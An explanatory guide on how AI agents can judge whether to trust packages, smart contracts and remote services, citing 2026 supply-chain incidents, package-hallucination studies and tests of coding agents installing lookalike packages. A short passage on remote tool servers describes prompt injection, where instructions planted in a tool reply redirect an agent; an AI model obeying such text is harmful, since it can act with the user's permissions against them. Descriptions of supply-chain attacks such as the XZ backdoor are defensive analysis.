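# How an AI agent should judge whether to trust code it is asked to call

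## What an agent relies on when it calls outside code

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by running commands, calling tools or sending transactions. Strangers wrote nearly all the code it uses, and they often still control it. For example, an agent might install components from a public store to build a web page, send instructions to a program on a blockchain to put savings into a lending service, or query a company's server to find out what a customer ordered last week. Before a call, it can check the code's identity, its published source, its record in use and who can still change it. It can also look at any security audits (reviews by people looking for flaws) and formal verification (mathematical proof that the code meets a written specification), and run its own tests. How much this evidence is worth depends on what the call can do.

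The model only produces text. A harness, which is ordinary software, picks out the actions in that text (such as a command for the computer's shell or a named function with its arguments), carries them out and feeds the results back as more text. The harness can also block an action or hold it until a person approves. Users control the harness with configuration files, which also bring in outside code. These files may include skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a kind of task, and hooks, which run code at set moments. They may also name tool servers, which are programs that offer functions an agent can call, often through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,660 such setups in public repositories on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code,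 and found a median of six components in each.

### Installing a package

Suppose a user tells an agent to add spreadsheet export to a web application. The agent will probably use a package, which is reusable code that a project downloads and runs as part of itself, instead of writing the spreadsheet code. It picks one and runs `npm install` with the package's name. npm is the main registry, or public collection of packages, for JavaScript, and PyPI is its counterpart for Python. The install program looks up the name, chooses a version (normally the newest, unless the project asks for another) and downloads it. It then downloads the packages that this one needs, the packages those need, and so on until nothing is missing.

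The agent chooses one package, but the project may end up with a dependency tree of dozens of packages from dozens of maintainers, most of whom neither the agent nor the user has heard of. All of this code runs with the same rights, so a carefully written package still carries the risks of any careless one it depends on. A project can use a lockfile to record the exact version of every package in the tree, so that later installations can reproduce it. Without a lockfile, the same command can install different code next week.

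For most of npm's history, a package could run scripts during installation, before anything called its code. The security company Semgrep complained in *RIP post/preinstall scripts* (2026) that this handed control of the machine to every package in the dependency tree. Version 12, released in July 2026, runs such scripts only where the project explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). By default it also refuses dependencies that come from a Git repository or a bare web address. The block on scripts also covers packages that compile part of themselves during installation without a script of their own, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) had warned a month earlier. Some legitimate packages need these install steps, and an agent can run the command that approves them, so the new default protects most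 where the harness reserves approval for a person.

Blocking the scripts delays when a package's code can first run, but does not limit what that code can do. Once the application or a test loads the package, its code normally runs with the user's own rights and can open any file the user can open. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the malicious code in an August 2026 campaign targeted npm and GitHub tokens, Amazon cloud credentials, Kubernetes secrets, and Stripe and Slack tokens, and also scanned the file system. A coding agent's machine is likely to hold several of these credentials because the agent needs them for its work.

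### Sending a transaction to a smart contract

Now the user asks the agent to lend $5,000 worth of a digital token. The other party to the loan is a smart contract, a program, stored on a blockchain, that holds or moves assets when someone calls it. Several contracts that together offer a financial service, such as lending or exchange, make up a decentralised finance (DeFi) protocol.

*SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on DeFi, describes a transaction as a change to the system's state, which includes users' balances and the protocols' own records. A smart contract is code that translates into one or more functions that produce such changes. In practice, the harness builds a message with the contract's address, the function and the amount, and signs it with the wallet's private key, the secret that gives control over the tokens. The tokens move when the network puts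 the message in a block. Often the harness must first send another transaction, a token approval, which gives the contract standing permission to take tokens from the wallet, with or without a limit.

Either every step of a blockchain transaction takes effect or none does. This prevents half-finished trades, but a trade can still run exactly as the code dictates and leave the user with nothing, and there is no bank to ask for a refund. After a thief took about $353,000 from the portfolio service DiversiFi in November 2026, the company offered a 40% bounty for the return of the rest, according to DefiLlama's *Crypto Hacks*, a running list of thefts. Occasionally an intermediary stops part of the stolen money. In a $3.7 million theft from the lending protocol Kava Lend that month, a bridge between blockchains blocked about $612,000.

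Contracts have dependencies too, because one contract can call another. Some protocols consist largely of such calls, such as the services Zhou and colleagues mention that combine an exchange and a lending platform run by other teams. Unlike a package's dependencies, which are copied to the user's disk, a contract's dependencies are live, so the outcome depends on the code and balances at the other addresses at the moment of the call. It may also depend on people and machines outside the blockchain, such as an oracle (a service that feeds in prices) or an operator who holds the keys to upgrade or freeze the contract. Zhou and colleagues compared 181 incidents from 2018 to 2022 with the research papers and audit reports of the time, and found that academia and industry lagged behind attackers on unsafe dependencies between protocols.

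### Querying a remote service

For the last request, the user wants to know which orders are running late. The agent calls a remote API, which is a set of requests that a company's server accepts, or a remote tool server. With a tool server, the harness first fetches a list of the available functions and their descriptions and gives it to the model. The model picks a function and fills in the arguments, and the harness sends them to the server. The operator's computer then runs code that nobody on the agent's side can see and returns text, which the model works from.

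The call sends whatever the agent put into the arguments to somebody else's machine. The reply carries a less obvious risk, known as prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and its material as one stream of text, so an instruction planted in the reply can change what the agent does next. The harm can then go well beyond a wrong answer about late orders, to anything the agent has permission to do. Those permissions are sometimes broad. Kapner and colleagues found that 2.5% of setups allowed unrestricted shell commands or broad use of programs that can run other code, and that 3.8% included skills with broad advance approval to use tools.

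The operator of a remote service can also replace its code between calls without giving the caller a new version number. DefiLlama records that an attacker did this in November 2026, inserting malicious code into scripts from the web-testing company Optimizely that 178 organisations, including the BBC and HSBC, were using.

Many tool servers run on the user's own machine, and the agent then relies on both a package and the text it returns. Of the 1,063 setups with MCP configuration that Kapner and colleagues examined, 24.5% named at least one such package without fixing its version, so an unchanged configuration file could start different code from one week to the next. This figure is based on what the files declare, so it does not show which versions ran. The sample also leans towards repositories that advertise their agent tooling.

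### Four ways trust fails

Some code is malicious from the start. The npm package indexed-btree, which appeared in June 2026, imitated a legitimate package called sorted-btree and logged millions of downloads before its removal, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026). Its malicious code ran when a program used the package rather than during installation, so npm's new default would not have stopped it.

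Other code starts out good, but an attacker later takes it over. In the August 2026 campaign that Muncaster describes, attackers got into the GitHub account of one maintainer of the storage library keyv, and malicious code spread to more than 430 packages. This is a supply-chain attack, which harms users by tampering with something they depend on.

An agent may also call code that was written in good faith but has a flaw. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* reports that the exchange protocol Balancer V2 lost $128 million in 2025 on six blockchains at once, because all six ran the same faulty logic.

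Code can be sound while its operator is compromised. In November 2026 an attacker broke into a hosting account at The Moats, a protocol that pays rewards on locked tokens, found administrators' keys on the server and withdrew about $600,000. DefiLlama notes that nobody had exploited the contracts.

The distinction matters because evidence against one kind of failure can be useless for judging another. A careful reader of the source might have caught indexed-btree, or with more luck the flaw in Balancer, but would have found nothing wrong in The Moats' contracts. Anyone who approved the package flat-cache in July 2026 could have been right about the code at the time, but the approval would no longer have been sound in August, when the keyv attackers reached the package.

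Some failures are hard to assign to one category. In late November 2026, somebody used the governance account of a protocol called POTS Money to create tokens and sell them for about $5.7 million. DefiLlama lists this as a key compromise but adds that it could have been a misuse of legitimate powers, and the two look alike from outside. A failure in one part of a system can also cause a loss in another. DiversiFi's loss began with an outdated third-party dependency in the machinery that updated its prices and ended in vaults on a blockchain. A user who had checked only the vault contracts would have missed the dependency.

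### How often it happens, and how much it costs

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that GitHub published more than 6,500 advisories about malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day, up from roughly 6,200 the year before. The count includes only malware that somebody found and reported, and it doesn't measure how many people installed each package. An agent that picks npm packages by name is choosing from a registry where malicious packages appear every day.

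DefiLlama put all-time DeFi losses at $9.364 billion as of December 6, 2026. Another often-quoted figure, $8.855 billion across 383 incidents in 2026 alone, covers all of crypto, and $6.36 billion of it comes from the theft at Binance in late October. Binance is an exchange, a company that holds its customers' assets, so its losses are weak evidence of whether smart contracts are safe to call. Immunefi, a security firm that pays for reports of flaws, leaves exchanges out of its yearly figures for the same reason. By its count, DeFi protocols lost $2.62 billion in 2022, $534 million in 2024 and $680 million in 2025.

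The yearly totals are less informative than they look because a few large thefts can shift them. The median loss fell from $6 million in 2022 to $1.5 million in 2025, even as the number of incidents rose. DefiLlama (2026) recorded 99 hacks in the second quarter of 2026, the most it had recorded in any quarter. For someone choosing a protocol to call, how often hacks happen probably matters more than the total stolen.

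Which type of failure appears most costly also depends on whether exchanges are counted. Within DeFi protocols, flaws in the logic of individual applications caused 89% of losses in 2025, according to Immunefi. When exchanges are included, compromised operators account for the largest losses. In the extreme case, Binance, hackers reached two engineers' computers through a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement, then used a third engineer's computer to take the money, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool also played a part. Customers bore the risk of this software even though they had never run any of it.

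### Trust in what, exactly

Before anyone can check a claim that a package is safe, the claim must specify the release, the task, the environment and the time. For example, someone could check the claim that release 4.2.1 is safe to use this afternoon for formatting dates in a build that holds no credentials.

The release matters because a package's name covers all its versions, good and bad. In September 2025 an attacker tricked one npm maintainer into giving up login details and published altered versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages. The bad versions were available for roughly two hours, GitHub recounts. A project that stayed on the previous release of chalk was fine, and one that updated automatically during those two hours was not. (Hence the cooldown, a rule that a new release may not be installed until it has been public for a set time.)

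What the agent asks the code to do matters just as much. Reading a balance from a contract puts no tokens at risk, a deposit risks the amount deposited, and an unlimited approval risks every token of that kind in the wallet for as long as the approval is in effect. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything loses ten cents on average on a $100 deposit and $1,000 on a $1 million deposit, so evidence that is good enough for a small trial may be far from enough for a company's treasury. Installing a package risks whatever the credentials on the machine can access, which is harder to see because the install command shows no amount.

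A sound judgement about code can become outdated even if the code stays the same. When researchers find a flaw in an old release and list it publicly, the release becomes a known-vulnerable version, though it is identical to what the agent installed. With contracts, the conditions they run in can change too. The arithmetic flaw at Kava Lend caused damage in a market whose effective supply had become extremely small, and a test of the same calculation in a market with ample supply could have missed it.

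## Checking that a name leads to the intended code

An agent usually starts with a name or an address that it read in a document, got from the user or recalled from training, rather than with a particular release or contract. A registry turns a package name into a file, and a marketplace does the same for an editor extension. A contract address leads straight to code on the blockchain, but the agent still has to get the address from somewhere. In each case, the agent can check what it is about to run against a second source, although the check is worth little if one intruder could have changed both sources.

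### From a package name to a file

When an agent installs a package by name, the registry returns a download address and a hash for each version of the package. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one. The install program computes the hash of the file it received and stops if it doesn't match the registry's. This catches a damaged download but not a wrong name, because the registry's hash and the file both belong to whatever package the agent asked for. A lockfile adds a little protection by keeping the hash from an earlier installation, so a later installation fails if the file for that version has changed.

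To check the name itself, the agent needs a source outside the registry, usually the website or repository of the project whose code it wants. It should start from the project and see which package name the project's own instructions give. Going the other way is much weaker. Registry pages usually link to a source repository, but the publisher fills in the link, and the publisher of a copycat can link to the genuine project. (A provenance record, a signed statement of which source and build process produced a package, makes this harder to fake.)

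The name in a program's code may also differ from the package's name. Python programs import the machine-learning library scikit-learn as `sklearn`, which is also the name of an obsolete placeholder package. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports that the placeholder had about 1.77 million downloads in 30 days, although its page tells people to install scikit-learn instead. The placeholder is harmless, but an agent that turns import names into install commands will eventually request a package nobody intended.

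A package name identifies code only together with a registry. Companies often run private registries beside the public one, and an installer can search several. Python's pip then takes the highest version it finds, whichever registry offers it. So the agent also has to check the registries the installer will use against a list that the user or employer approved. That list should be in the harness's settings rather than in the project's files, where anyone who can edit those files could change it.

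### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published, an error that researchers call package hallucination. Anyone can then register the invented name, which makes the install command work. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado tested whether people would run such a command. Lanyado asked several models 2,500 coding questions, published a harmless package under one of the names they repeatedly invented, and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated scanners and mirrors probably made some of these downloads.

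The main measurement comes from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), in which 16 models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of frequently downloaded packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands in the output and asked each model which packages its code needed. They counted a name as invented if it was not in the package registries' lists from January 2024.

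Spracklen and colleagues found that 19.7% of the 2.23 million package names produced by models were invented. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all of them OpenAI's, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. When the researchers repeated 500 of the prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names came back every time and 39% never did. Recurring names are more useful to an attacker, who can find them by asking the same model the same question.

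Those models are long out of date. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and later checked each package name against the live registries. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. None of the five improved on the best model of 2024, but the open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, had caught up with the commercial ones at 4.8%. Earlier versions of the paper gave higher rates, mostly because they had counted correct import names as invented packages.

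Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented. By the paper's counts, these are under 5% of the distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions, so an attacker who registered a few of them could reach users of several companies' models. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) reran prompts from real chatbot conversations on newer models and found fewer invented names than before, mostly one-offs. However, it used different prompts from Churilov's and did not look for names shared across a group of leading models.

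Attackers have been slow to register the names. Of the 2,282 that Churilov collected, 25 had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those carried malware. The list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time. This had no visible effect on registrations, but the test could have detected only a large effect. It is more worrying that at least 23 package names that the models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries then removed.

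Small models that people run on their own computers do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight of them in four programming languages, and 39% of the package names from the smallest DeepSeek model were invented. Larger models in the same families had rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower.

Looking up a name and refusing it if it doesn't exist only stops installs that would have failed anyway. This check, which the dependency checker in *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) does among other things, lets through wrong names that someone has already registered. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names from small local models already exist on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. This doesn't contradict Churilov's figure of about 1%, which covers only names that were free when the model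 produced them.

Asking the model whether a name is real helps somewhat. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested this way distinguished real names from invented ones with more than 75% accuracy. But the check is hardly independent, because the answer comes from the same training as the mistake. An agent with web access can do better by finding the project first and taking the name from it.

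These rates are all for models writing code from memory, and agents may do better. Bagmar and Saraf gave agents a project that used the task-queue library Celery but didn't name the package in its documentation. All seven models worked out the right name in every run. But Celery is very well known, so the test is weak evidence about obscure packages.

### Lookalike names in setup instructions

Agents often take package names from a project's own files, and those files can be wrong or malicious. In June 2026 Bagmar and Saraf tested nine pairings of harness and model on projects whose setup instructions led to a lookalike package, an untrusted registry or a version with known vulnerabilities. They asked each agent to set up the project and install what it needed, without mentioning security. They counted a problem as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing.

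The table gives the number of runs that each pairing caught, for two kinds of lookalike name and two kinds of untrusted registry.

| Harness and model | Obvious misspelling (of 30) | Changed hyphen or dot (of 30) | Registry on the same machine (of 10) | Registry on the internet (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 29 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
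| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 30 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 30 | 29 | 3 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 29 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The agents were good at spotting wrong names, but in 91 of 1,080 runs across four sets of lookalikes, they tried to install the wrong package. More than half of these failures involved a changed hyphen or dot, and Cursor accounted for 28 of them. In 68 of the 91 runs, the agent flagged the name only after issuing the install command. The lookalike names were unregistered, so nothing harmful ran, but with a real malicious package the warning could have come too late.

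Most pairings of model and coding tool missed the untrusted registries. Many companies routinely use an extra registry address, and the agents generally treated it as normal. Only Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught both kinds of untrusted registry every time. When it refused the registry on the same machine, it had downloaded the package without installing it, opened it and found code that looked for credentials. No pairing refused a known-vulnerable version in any of 270 runs.

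The harness made a large difference even with the same model and project. Opus 4.8 caught the registry on the same machine in all ten runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in a longer test with Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 caught the registry on the internet in all ten runs in Copilot CLI but in none in Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf credit a pause before commands in Claude Code and security guidance in Copilot's system prompt. They may be right, but the experiment compared whole harnesses, so it can't show which feature was responsible.

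The models often failed to use knowledge they had. In a follow-up, Sonnet 4.6 installed the malicious package from the untrusted registry all ten times, then identified it all ten times when the user asked for a quick security review. Asking for a check before installation helps only with the problems the request mentions. For the three Codex models, an instruction to check package sources raised the catch rate in one registry case from 0% to 93%, but the rate stayed at 0% for a package version with a known vulnerability.

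It is more dependable for the harness to check every install command before running it. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a check for Claude Code that compares each name with those of popular packages, looks it up on PyPI, and blocks registries that are not on an approved list, among other tests. It stopped the install in 10 of 11 scenarios. It also wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most-downloaded PyPI packages because their names differ from another package's by one character. The 10 of 11 result makes the check look better than it is, because the researchers built it with these scenarios in mind. In the scenario it missed, an error message recommended a real but unrelated package, which all nine pairings refused on their own. Software is better than a model at comparing addresses against a list, but worse at recognising that a package is irrelevant to the project.

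### Contract addresses

A smart contract's address is the equivalent of a package name. On Ethereum and compatible blockchains, the address is 0x followed by 40 hexadecimal digits. Nobody reviews what people put on the blockchain, so anyone can create a token with the same name and symbol as a well-known one. The name a wallet displays is therefore poor evidence of identity, and the agent has to check the address.

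Suppose the agent from the earlier example has found a lending protocol's address in its documentation. The harness should copy the address directly, because a model that retypes 40 digits can get one wrong. Many addresses mix capital and small letters in a pattern that works as a checksum, which catches most typing errors. A thief's address has a valid checksum too, so the agent still needs a second source for the address.

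An agent can check a contract's address against the list of deployed contracts in the project's code repository, the labels on a block explorer (a website that displays the blockchain's contents), or an audit report that names the addresses. Sources vary in how independent they are of each other. A protocol's documentation and application often share a web domain, and anyone who takes over the domain can change both. The repository normally has separate logins, and a recent intruder can't alter a copy of an audit report saved months ago. Some protocols also keep a contract that lists the addresses of their other contracts, which is useful once the agent has confirmed the address of the list.

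The agent must compare all 40 digits of the address, because wallets often show only the first and last few, and a thief can generate another address that matches those. The agent also should not copy an address from the wallet's recent transactions, where a stranger may have planted a lookalike by sending a tiny payment.

The agent must also check which blockchain it is using, because the same address can hold the intended contract on one network and different code, or none, on another. It can ask a node, a computer that keeps a copy of the blockchain, whether there is any code at the address. This is worth doing before sending funds, because a transfer to an address without code still goes through, and there may be nobody who can return the money. If two sources disagree about the address, the agent should stop and ask the user.

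### The altered extension in Cursor's marketplace

Cursor, a code editor based on Microsoft's VS Code, has its own marketplace for extensions. One of these is the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On October 29, 2026, the marketplace served an altered copy of this extension from roughly 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. At most 5,000 users installed the altered copy, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026).

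Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that the breach began at another company, Fireworks AI, when an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to it. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, quotes Cursor's account of the last step, in which the attacker used another stolen credential to put the altered copies directly on the cache that served the marketplace. This bypassed Anthropic's own release channels. Anthropic later published a clean version, 2.1.314, on Microsoft's marketplace and on Open VSX, a public marketplace that other editors use.

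The altered extension tried to enable remote login on the user's machine and sent details about the machine to the attacker. Cursor found that on most Windows and macOS machines, the extension lacked the administrator rights to enable remote login but still added the attacker's login key.

An agent that checked the name would have found nothing wrong, because the extension had the right publisher, the right name and a plausible version number, 2.1.313. The Hacker News reports that the malicious part was 66 lines placed ahead of the genuine code. The agent could have detected the change by downloading the publisher's copy of the same version, for the same operating system, from Open VSX or Microsoft's marketplace and comparing the hashes. If the version was missing there, the agent would have had a reason to wait.

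A hash shown on Cursor's marketplace would have been weaker evidence, because an intruder who can replace a file may also be able to replace the hash beside it. A signature made with a key that only Anthropic held would have worked without a second download, provided the editor checked it. Either check belongs in the software that installs updates, because many users had automatic updates on, so no agent or person would have looked at the file first.

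An extension in one marketplace may also be missing from another. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* describes the security firm Koi's finding that Cursor and three similar editors had inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions but used Open VSX, where many of those extensions were missing and strangers could claim the publisher names. A recommendation that was sound in Microsoft's marketplace could therefore lead to a stranger's code on Open VSX.

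### What a confirmed identity leaves open

The code the agent meant to get may itself be harmful. Comparing hashes would have exposed the altered Claude Code extension, but not the altered versions of chalk from September 2025. Those came from npm, under the right name and from the maintainer's own account, so every official copy matched. The same thing happened on PyPI in 2026 with LiteLLM, a package for calling language models. Bagmar and Saraf note that its malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads in under three hours.

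The intended code can also contain mistakes, even if its developers wrote it in good faith. In 2025, a depositor who checked every digit of Balancer V2's address against three independent sources would have reached the genuine contract, but its logic was faulty.

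## Published source and whether it is what runs

After confirming a package's name or a contract's address, an agent can look at the source code, the text that programmers write and that a compiler or other build tool turns into the form that runs. Whether the source is public, whether it matches what runs and whether anyone has read it are separate questions. Balancer V2's source was public and matched its contracts, and professional reviewers had read it, but it still contained the flaw.

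### Whether there is source to read

A blockchain stores a contract as bytecode, a string of low-level instructions, and publishing the source is optional. If the source isn't published, anyone can still decompile the bytecode, but the result is a rough reconstruction without the original names and comments. An npm or PyPI package usually arrives as readable code, because JavaScript and Python programs run from text. But some packages contain compiled parts or minified code, which has shortened names and no line breaks. Even if a remote service publishes its source, the caller can't confirm that the server is running it.

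A package may also lack a public repository to compare it with. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026), Solarin, Kalu and colleagues examined npm, PyPI and the main registries for Rust and Ruby. Between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages had no valid link to a repository, depending on the registry.

### Source verification for contracts

Source verification shows that published source belongs to the code at a particular address. Block explorers such as Etherscan offer it, as does Sourcify, an open-source service. The procedure repeats the original compilation:

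1. Someone, usually the developer, submits the source files along with the compiler's version and settings. These details matter because another version of the compiler can turn the same source into different bytecode.
2. The service runs that compiler on the files.
3. It fetches the bytecode stored at the address and sets aside the parts that can legitimately differ, such as the addresses of shared libraries and constants that the developer set at deployment.
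4. It compares the rest. If any instruction differs, verification fails.

The compiler for Solidity, the most common contract language, normally ends the bytecode with a fingerprint of the settings and every source file, including comments. In a full match, both the instructions and the fingerprints are identical, so the published files are the ones the developer compiled. In a partial match, only the instructions are identical. The published source still describes what the contract does, but its comments or variable names may have changed since the original compilation.

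This matters because both people and language models rely on names and comments when they read code. Comments have no effect on the bytecode, so a developer can write that users can always withdraw even if they can't. A full match shows that the comment is original, but not that it is true.

Verification labels vary between services. On Etherscan, "similar match" means the site has verified source for another contract with the same bytecode. An agent can look up the label in seconds. If a large sum is at stake, it can compile the files itself rather than rely on the explorer.

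Even a full match covers only the instructions. Two contracts with identical code can have different owners or price sources, because these are often set in each contract's storage. If the contract passes its calls on to a second one, as upgradeable contracts usually do, the agent has to check the second one too. No kind of match is evidence of safety, because a thief can publish and verify the source of a contract designed to steal, and some users will take the explorer's tick as an endorsement.

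### Why a package can differ from its repository

Registries such as npm and PyPI do not compare a package with its published source. Maintainers build the package on their own computers or a hired service and upload the result. Solarin and colleagues contrast this with Debian, a version of Linux whose organisers build each package from source on their own machines and record how they did it.

A package's archive often differs from its repository for good reasons. For example, many developers write in TypeScript and publish the JavaScript that a build tool makes from it. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) counted "phantom" files, which are in a package's archive but not in its repository. It found about 123,000 in the npm updates it covered, and 89.4% were JavaScript files, many of them probably build output. It found more than 146,000 on PyPI, but 84.4% came from a single package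 that contained the source of its project's website.

Simply comparing files therefore raises many false alarms. An agent can narrow the search by first checking phantom files that run during installation or building, but generated scripts are common among those too. The most serious supply-chain attack of 2024 depended on people being used to such differences.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on nearly every Linux system. In early 2024, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a hidden backdoor, after spending more than two years earning the original author's trust. On affected systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard service for remote login.

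Most of the backdoor was in the public repository, disguised as test data, and did nothing by itself. The altered build script that activated it was only in the release archives that Jia Tan uploaded. Linux distributions usually built from those archives, so they got both parts. Anyone could have compared the archive with the repository and seen the extra script, but release archives for this type of project routinely include standard scripts that the repository lacks, so it looked normal.

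As far as anyone knows, nobody noticed the mismatch until Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, looked into slow SSH logins. He was measuring performance on a test edition of Debian when the logins used too much processor time and took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ, found the script that was only in the archives, and reported it on March 29. The bad versions had reached the development and testing editions of several distributions, but hardly any stable ones.

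Public source helped Freund work out the cause, which would have been much harder with a closed program. But nobody had spotted the disguised test data, which had been in the repository for about five weeks. Rebuilding XZ from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor. A rebuild would have helped only if it used the repository alone, because the backdoor would then have been inactive and the result would have differed from a build made from the archive.

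### Provenance records

A provenance record connects an archive to a commit, which is one saved state of a repository. npm introduced these records in 2023. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) explains that users could already look inside a package, but doing so didn't help them find out where it came from.

To create a signed provenance statement, a maintainer writes the release steps as a workflow, a script that a service such as GitHub Actions runs on its own machines. During the run, the service issues a short-lived token that identifies the repository and the workflow. A public signing service checks the token, and the workflow can then sign a statement containing the archive's hash, the repository, the commit and the workflow. The registry publishes the statement with the package. An agent can check the signature and the hash, then confirm that the repository is the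 project's own.

The last step is essential because a copycat can produce a valid record for its own repository, but can't easily produce one for somebody else's. A thief who steals a maintainer's password and uploads an archive from another computer would have the same difficulty. For XZ, a record would have required Jia Tan to put the altered script in the repository or the workflow, where other people were more likely to see it. A maintainer who controlled both could still have done that.

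Since July 2025, npm has automatically created the records for most packages that use Trusted Publishing, a feature that lets an approved workflow publish without a stored password (GitHub, 2025). According to npm, a package gets no automatic record if its repository is private, if it uses the build service CircleCI, or if its maintainers have turned automatic records off. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that Trusted Publishing does not show that the code is safe or that its authors are trustworthy.

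Estimates of how many packages carry a record differ widely. Solarin and colleagues found one on the latest release of 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that 43% of the npm packages and 40% of the PyPI packages it sampled had at least one release with a record. It sampled only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and part of its sample favoured frequent publishers, who tend to automate their releases. An agent that chooses active projects will see records fairly often, but it is unlikely to find one for every package in a dependency tree.

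A missing record is therefore normal, but it may be a warning if earlier releases had one. Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has had an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, and 16 failed to install. Fourteen of those failures came from a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. Among recently updated packages, the rule blocked 7.6%.

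The rule would have had few chances to catch an attack, because only 17.5% of the attacked packages in a census of npm malware advisories had earlier evidence to compare a bad release against. Santos-Grueiro also replayed known credential thefts and found that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding evidence, using access they already had. The check takes little work and, in the replay, caught attackers who hadn't added that evidence, but an agent that treats every block as an attack will reject many ordinary maintenance releases.

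### Valid records on malicious packages

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious archives across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web-development tools. All had valid provenance records listing the right repository, workflow and branch. SLSA (2026), the project that defines the format of these records, explains that the attackers ran their own code inside TanStack's genuine release process. The records correctly identified where the packages were built, but the attackers controlled the build.

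SLSA grades build systems by how well they resist this. npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing credentials out of their reach. SLSA says these requirements would have prevented this attack. Several news reports said the TanStack packages had level 3 records, but SLSA disputes this. An agent that relies on a level should therefore find out what the build service guarantees.

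The one visible oddity was that both workflow runs that published the malicious packages ended in failure, because TanStack's tests caught a problem after the attackers' code had already published them. The usual tools for verifying provenance don't check whether the run succeeded. An agent could check this, although SLSA points out that an attacker with full control of a build can make it look normal.

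Three weeks later, more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages appeared with a program that stole credentials. According to Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, someone used a maintainer's account to run a fake release workflow from temporary branches (separate lines of work in the repository). These packages had valid records too. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another case from September.

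Since the signing certificate normally includes the branch, an agent could have compared it with the branch behind earlier Red Hat releases, but this comparison is noisy. Santos-Grueiro tried a rule requiring the full signing identity to stay the same, and it raised an alert on 75.8% of packages with at least two such signed releases, largely because the branch or version tag had changed. A rule that ignores the branch raises fewer alerts, but would have missed the branch difference at Red Hat.

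### The Trusted Publishing flaw

At TanStack and Red Hat, attackers misused a genuine project's release process. In June 2026, the security company Bloom reported a flaw in npm itself. npm decided who could publish a package by checking the name of the approved repository, but not the permanent number GitHub also gives each repository. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, a stranger could sometimes claim the old name and gain the right to publish the package without stealing anything (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*).

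A release made this way would also have come with a valid provenance record, listing a real build from a real repository under a name that npm still associated with the maintainer. An agent might have noticed that the project's website now pointed to a different repository, but legitimate projects move too. According to GitHub (2023), npm shows an error on a package's page when it can't find the repository or commit in the record. That error is another possible clue, and it should prompt the agent to find out where the project went before it accepts a newer release.

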